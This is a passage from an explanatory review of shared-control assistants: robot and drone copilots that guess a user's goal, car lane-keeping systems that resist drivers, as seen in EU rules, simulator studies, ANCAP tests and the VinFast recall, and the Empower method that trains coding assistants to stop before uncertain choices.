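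In *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation* (Zhang, Tron and Khurshid, 2021), 12 people flew a simulated drone with a copilot that replaced unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones. A force on the control, proportional to the difference between the two commands, let people feel how much the copilot had changed their commands. The study included unassisted flight, and assistance with the force improved performance and satisfaction. The copilot didn't guess a goal, so the force couldn't reveal a wrong guess.

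The 2026 system in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* does convey a guessed goal, through the way the arm responds. Below a set level of confidence, it resists movement with a strength of

resistance = 2 − d × cosine of the angle between the person's direction and the copilot's

The number d rises with confidence. When d is 1, the resistance is 1 if the two directions agree, 2 if they are at right angles and 3 if they are opposite. Above the set level, the minus sign becomes a plus and the field acts like a spring, pulling the arm along most strongly when the person and copilot agree. In both cases, a sluggish arm means that the copilot is heading elsewhere. But when the copilot's guess is wrong, the arm is sluggish in the direction the person needs.

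Twelve people picked up stationery from a desk using direct control, ordinary shared control and the guidance field. In one scenario they kept the same goal, in another they switched goals when they heard a sound, and in a third they alternated between goals, for example from A to B and back to A. Because the copilot's guess lags behind a change of goal, the last two scenarios come close to deliberately causing a wrong guess.

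Ordinary shared control, in which the copilot did not communicate its guess, was faster than direct control, and the guidance field was faster still. But when people alternated between goals, disagreement, meaning how far the person's commands and the copilot's pointed in different directions, was higher with ordinary shared control than with direct control.

The guidance field significantly reduced disagreement, and 10 of the 12 people preferred it. They may have understood the copilot better, or the field may have nudged them into agreeing with it. Their faster grasps suggest that the field didn't hold them to old goals for long. But the field also steered the arm away from awkward joint positions, and the study didn't test it without that feature, so showing the guess may not account for all of the time saved. The study also didn't give participants a second task, like the game in the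 wristband study, which could have shown whether feeling the guess takes less attention than looking at it.

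## Driver assistance and coding assistants in use

Many new cars have a lane-keeping system, which steers the car back when it starts to leave its lane. This copilot has to distinguish only two goals, staying in the lane and leaving it. If a driver moves over to pass a cyclist and the system treats this as drifting, it will steer toward the cyclist. A coding assistant can similarly misjudge what a programmer means to write when it suggests the next lines of a program. Far more people use these products than have taken part in laboratory experiments, but there is rarely a record of what the user wanted.

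### How a car judges the driver's intention

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets technical rules for the emergency lane-keeping systems that cars and light vans in the EU must have. These systems should correct the car's path only when the driver is leaving the lane unintentionally. They must be able to correct the path at solid lines, but need only give a warning at dashed lines, which drivers may legally cross. The European Commission explains that it requires only a warning there because current technology has particular difficulty telling whether a driver means to cross a dashed line, and because unnecessary corrections may prompt drivers to switch the system off.

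At speeds up to 100 kilometres an hour, the system must be able to keep a car drifting sideways at 0.2 to 0.5 metres a second from crossing a solid line by more than 30 centimetres. At 0.4 metres a second, a car covers those 30 centimetres in three-quarters of a second, so the system has little time to gather evidence about the driver's intention.

Manufacturers may suppress the correction when a manoeuvre seems deliberate, but they must show that an unintended drift in the tested range would not trigger the suppression. The system therefore needs more evidence of intention than a slow sideways movement. An attentive driver easing away from a parked car at 0.4 metres a second may follow the same path as one who is falling asleep.

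One such piece of evidence is the turn signal. *'Dangerous', 'annoying' and 'absolutely hopeless'*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, advises drivers to signal when changing lanes or overtaking so that the car won't try to intervene. Another is how hard the driver turns the wheel. Kim's (2019) patent application, *Lane Keeping Assist Method and System*, describes a system that compares the driver's steering torque, or twisting force, with a threshold. After a turn signal, the system adjusts the threshold according to the gap between the car's actual and target paths. But a driver who swerves around a pothole may have no time to signal, and a system of this kind can keep steering the other way until the driver's torque passes the threshold.

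EU law limits the force a driver needs to override a steering correction to 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram object. A driver who pushes hard enough therefore regains control, unlike a pilot whose commands are blended with the system's in a fixed proportion. The required tests check whether the correction keeps the car in its lane, whether its warnings work and whether the driver can override it. None measures how often it resists a deliberate manoeuvre.

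### Help that ignores the obstacle

Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues (2014), in *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation*, tested a copilot in a situation where the driver had to swerve. Thirty people drove a simulated car at 50 kilometres an hour along a 6-metre-wide road. They had to steer left around an obstacle marked by pylons, through a 2.5-metre gap, without leaving the road. The copilot predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and acted if the car was about to leave the road. It took no account of the pylons, so it helped the driver stay on the road but not avoid the obstacle.

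In one mode, the copilot applied a light force to the steering wheel, which the driver could resist. In another, it changed the angle of the front wheels without moving the steering wheel, and the driver could not override it. A third mode combined the two. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car left the road or hit the pylons.

| Help | Left the road | Hit the pylons |
|---|---|---|
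| None | 52.9 | 29.5 |
| Light force on the steering wheel | 57.5 | 20.3 |
| Control of the front wheels | 0.95 | 43.3 |
| Both | 0.48 | 44.4 |

Control of the front wheels almost eliminated road departures, but collisions with the pylons rose by nearly half. Everyone drove without help first, so practice should have reduced collisions in the later modes. Katzourakis and colleagues don't report a significance test for the collision percentages, but a separate score for straying toward the pylons or the road's edge differed significantly between this mode and driving without help.

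The extra collisions may have come from a habit that works well in an ordinary car. To get around an obstacle, drivers steer left and then right to straighten up. The copilot had already begun turning the front wheels to the right when some drivers added their usual right turn, and the combined turn sent the car toward the pylons. The researchers had explained the system beforehand, but they suspect that some drivers hadn't understood it.

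The copilot still seems to have improved the overall result. However often the two kinds of failure occurred in the same run, at least 55.7 percent of runs avoided both when the copilot controlled the front wheels, compared with at most 47.1 percent without help. Practice may account for some of that gain. But if the pylons represented a pedestrian and the road were bordered only by grass, the copilot would be worse than no help.

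The light force had no significant effect on the car's path, so it neither kept drivers on the road nor clearly hindered them. Stronger forces might have had more effect, but drivers in preliminary tests found them authoritarian, and the researchers didn't use them.

### Resistance at the steering wheel

Some drivers report similar conflicts on real roads. In *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, Deylen, Terrell and colleagues investigated complaints to ANCAP, the organisation that rates car safety in Australia and New Zealand. One driver said the system would "actively try to drive you into obstacles" when the driver swerved. The researchers analysed 655 tests of 28 vehicles, carried out between 2019 and 2024.

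To measure resistance, testers had a steering robot hold each car to a path across a lane line while the lane-keeping system steered against it. Some cars that had drawn complaints took more torque to override than the 3.5 newton metres ANCAP allows in its safety ratings. That limit equals about 18 newtons at the rim of a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, so a car can exceed it and still be well within the EU's limit.

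Some cars also failed to straighten up after a correction and kept moving toward the opposite side of the lane, often with more sideways speed than the lane-keeping system could handle. An unwanted correction can therefore create a new danger even if the driver doesn't resist it.

These tests confirm that some systems resist strongly, but they used a robot following a fixed path, so they can't show whether a person would have hit an obstacle. Deylen and colleagues call the complaints generally subjective and anecdotal, and note that some of the cars have probably had system updates since the tests.

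A US investigation provides clearer evidence that drivers can struggle to override a product. In September 2024, the road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating lane-keeping in the VinFast VF 8, an electric SUV, after reports from 14 owners. According to TTNews' *NHTSA Investigates Safety Issue Reported in VinFast Cars*, the investigation covered around 3,118 vehicles, or about 220 for each report.

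In August 2025, VinFast recalled 6,314 vehicles because they could steer in a way that was difficult for the driver to override in some wide, sweeping turns. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V559* (2025), VinFast attributed the problem to how it had tuned the steering torque. The remedy was new software that made overriding easier. VinFast reported no related crashes or injuries in the United States.

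Testing found that the recalled system stayed close to the inside line in sweeping turns, where the driver and the system usually share the goal of staying in the lane. The copilot therefore had the right goal but pursued it in a way the driver didn't want, and it resisted correction. The recall isn't evidence that the system treated deliberate lane changes as drifting.

Some of the 14 reports also described trouble detecting lanes. Sensor faults of this kind, and accidents they cause, are not evidence that the car misjudged the driver's intention, because it would steer wrongly even with correct information about what the driver wanted. In ANCAP's tests, for example, one car corrected its path in response to seams in the tarmac. One owner linked the VF 8's system to a crash that killed four people, but *VinFast VF 8 Lane Keep Assist Recall Closes Federal Investigation* reports that regulators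 found no evidence of a connection.

Complaints can't show how common these conflicts are. A driver who had to fight the steering wheel is more likely to report it than one who hardly noticed a correction, and many drivers with a problem never contact a regulator. A complaint also gives only the driver's later account of what they meant to do. The car may have recorded the steering torque, but not whether the driver was avoiding a cyclist or had looked away from the road.

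### Drivers who switch the system off

It is easier to observe whether drivers switch the system off. According to *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, researchers who checked 983 vehicles at service departments in 2016 found lane systems switched on in 51 percent. *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that a similar study that year by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, found them on in 87 percent of nearly 2,400 vehicles. Steering correction was on in 76 percent, and only the warning was on in another 11 percent.

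Surveys seem to show much wider rejection. Which? surveyed 1,584 British car owners in January 2025, and 42 percent said they turned lane-keeping off at least some of the time. Half of those owners said they found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* reports that nearly 45 percent of drivers have turned it off. Among more than 500 German truck drivers, the figure was 56 percent, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026).

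A check at a dealership records a setting at one moment, while drivers in a survey can report whether they have ever changed it. EU law requires lane-keeping to switch back on whenever the driver starts the car, so a mechanic who restarted the car would find it on even if the driver turned it off on every journey.

Whether drivers leave the system on also depends on how much effort it takes to switch off. The law requires at least two deliberate actions, and IIHS found that systems were more likely to be on if drivers had to switch them off through a settings menu instead of with a button. High use is therefore only weak evidence that drivers are happy with the corrections.

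Low use is also weak evidence that the corrections are wrong, because many drivers dislike the warning sounds. In 2016, systems that braked or steered were on more often than those that only warned. In the later study, 11 percent of vehicles had only the warning on. That is a closer measure of how many drivers reject the steering itself, but IIHS doesn't give their reasons.

Switching off lane-keeping removes the useful corrections along with the unwanted ones. Deylen and colleagues cite a forecast that widespread use of lane-keeping would reduce deaths in light vehicles in Australia by 11.9 percent. If that is roughly right, a driver who turns the system off after a few annoying corrections may lose more than they gain.

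A system that accepts small corrections from the driver might avoid some of this frustration. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of drivers whose cars can steer themselves along a lane. In some of these cars, the system stays on when the driver makes a small steering adjustment. Owners of those cars were 40 to 48 percent less likely than other owners to say they would leave the steering to the car in situations that most drivers would find unnerving. One explanation is that people hesitate to steer if doing so switches the system off and they have to reactivate it. The survey relied on drivers' own predictions of what they would do and did not measure their actual driving.

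### Where a code suggestion should stop

A coding assistant can't resist its user the way a steering system can, because a programmer can ignore an unwanted suggestion. It can still waste the programmer's time, and a mistake can take a lot of work to fix once accepted. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives the example of a programmer who accepts a large block of code and then has to fix the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. Its method, Empower, trains a language model to stop before a choice that the programmer should make.

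The training material consists of 4,138 competition problems, each with a program that a language model wrote in place of a person. The method picks a random point in a program and uses an untrained copy of the assistant to estimate how predictable the next part is. It then selects the longest stretch of the program for which

−log₂ P(stretch | program so far) < η

P is the probability of the whole stretch, and η sets how much uncertainty is acceptable. The assistant learns to write that stretch and stop. In the simulated tests, η was 0.32, so the stretch had to have a probability above 80 percent.

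Suppose a programmer has started a loop over a list of numbers. The next four tokens (short pieces of text) finish the line and have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95. The fifth begins the calculation inside the loop and has a probability of 0.5. The first four tokens have a combined probability of 89 percent, and adding the fifth lowers it to 45 percent. The suggestion therefore ends after the fourth token, and the programmer chooses the calculation.

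The link with empowerment, the measure of how much a person's actions can influence later states, comes from an inequality:

I(next text; later text | program so far) ≤ H(next text | program so far)

The left side is the programmer's influence on the rest of the program through the next piece of text. It can't exceed the entropy of that text, which is low when the text is easy to predict. So the programmer loses little influence if the assistant writes the predictable parts.

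However, a suggestion may stop at unpredictable text that doesn't matter, such as a variable name that can be hard to guess but makes no difference to what the program does. Small uncertainties also add up. If every token has a probability of 99 percent, the probability of the whole stretch falls below 80 percent at the 23rd token, even if the programmer has no real decision to make.

A more serious weakness is that the most predictable continuation may not be what a particular programmer wants. If 95 percent of programmers would sort a list in ascending order, the assistant may write an ascending sort for someone who wants descending order. Empower doesn't explicitly infer a goal, but its predictions reflect what programmers usually do. It makes the assistant less likely to continue when it is uncertain, but does little to prevent mistakes when the assistant is confident.

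### Tests with simulated programmers

The researchers tested Empower on 554 competition problems, using a language model to simulate the programmer. In each round, the model accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens, for at most 50 rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Empower and with the best alternative. The alternatives were untrained assistants and assistants trained on suggestions of fixed or random length.

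| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Gemma: best alternative | Llama as programmer: Empower | Llama: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower did best in all six combinations, although its two-point lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192 percent over a trained baseline, but the six improvements over assistants trained to suggest 20 tokens range from 31 to 191 percent and average about 107 percent.

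Every simulated programmer had an assistant, so the results can't show whether any of the assistants was worse than none. The programmers also couldn't change code already in the program, so one bad suggestion could ruin the rest. Real programmers can delete a bad suggestion, so the simulation makes mistakes more harmful than they usually are, which probably favours a cautious assistant.

Acceptance rate is a poor measure of how much a coding assistant's suggestions help. With Qwen3-14B and the Llama programmer, the programmer accepted 60 percent of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens, and 46 percent from Empower. But it solved only 17.4 percent of problems with the untrained assistant, compared with 24.9 percent with Empower. A short suggestion may look harmless but still take the program in the wrong direction.

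The researchers therefore also used a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. A wrong program scores 0, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

If the programmer reads 1,000 suggested tokens and writes 200, a correct program scores 0.82. The formula assumes that reading a token takes a fifth as much effort as writing one. The researchers chose that ratio because checking is often easier than writing, and did not measure it. Empower had the highest score in every combination.

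### Eighteen programmers

The user study compared Empower with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens. Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems. One problem was to simulate a player moving around a grid with lava squares. Participants had 25 minutes without an assistant, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

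| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted (percent) | 8.08 | 6.18 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in acceptance (p = 0.0002) and deletion (p = 0.0118) were statistically significant. Of the 18 participants, 78 percent said they would enjoy using Empower more in practice (p = 0.015). In a separate ranking, 17 said they had to delete its work less often. Only 61 percent found its suggestions more relevant, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

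People accepted fewer suggestions from Empower despite its higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person, compared with 21 for the untrained assistant. The main difference was in rejections, with about 191 per person for Empower and 312 for the untrained assistant.

The lower deletion figure may also partly reflect shorter suggestions, which leave less to delete. If accepted suggestions were about as long as the average suggestion, people deleted 22 percent of the accepted text with Empower and 16 percent with the untrained assistant. Empower may therefore have saved people work mainly by showing them less text, not by making each suggestion more accurate.

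The Empower assistant in this study was also much less cautious than the one in the simulated tests. The researchers set η at 4 because people in a pilot study tended to prefer that setting, so a training stretch needed a probability of only about 6 percent to qualify. A suggestion could therefore continue through several uncertain choices before it stopped.

The study doesn't report how many people solved the problem or how long they took with either assistant, and it gives no results from the 25 minutes without one. Even with those results, it would be hard to compare working with and without an assistant, because everyone had already worked on the problem before using one. The study provides good evidence that people preferred Empower to the untrained assistant, but it can't show whether the untrained assistant was worse than no assistant.

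### The cost of an unwanted suggestion

Rejecting a suggestion takes a moment's attention. If participants used the full 15 minutes, the untrained assistant made a suggestion every 2.7 seconds on average, and Empower made one every 4.3 seconds. If each rejection took half a second of attention, participants would have spent about 2.6 minutes rejecting the untrained assistant's suggestions and 1.6 minutes rejecting Empower's. The half second is an assumption, since the editor recorded keystrokes and accepted suggestions but not reading time.

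Most of these rejections may have had nothing to do with a misread intention. A programmer might reject code for the right function because it has a bug, or never look at it because they are busy typing. Deletions are just as ambiguous, because a programmer may accept a suggestion to save typing, knowing they will have to change the end.

Overall coding speed doesn't show why a programmer took longer with an assistant. The assistant may have suggested code for the wrong function, but the programmer may also have waited for suggestions or spent time finding bugs in code for the right one. A study could ask programmers to write down what they intend to do next before they see each suggestion. Reviewers could then judge separately whether the suggestion matched the intention and whether the code worked. The study could compare the time that followed each kind of mistake with the time taken for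 similar steps without an assistant.

The harm from a wrong suggestion will also depend on how much an assistant writes before the programmer checks it. The suggestions in this study averaged fewer than 100 characters, and the problems were small, self-contained exercises. If an assistant writes a whole program before anyone looks at it, a wrong assumption near the start can affect everything that follows, and the programmer may have to discard much more than the roughly 10 characters people deleted here.
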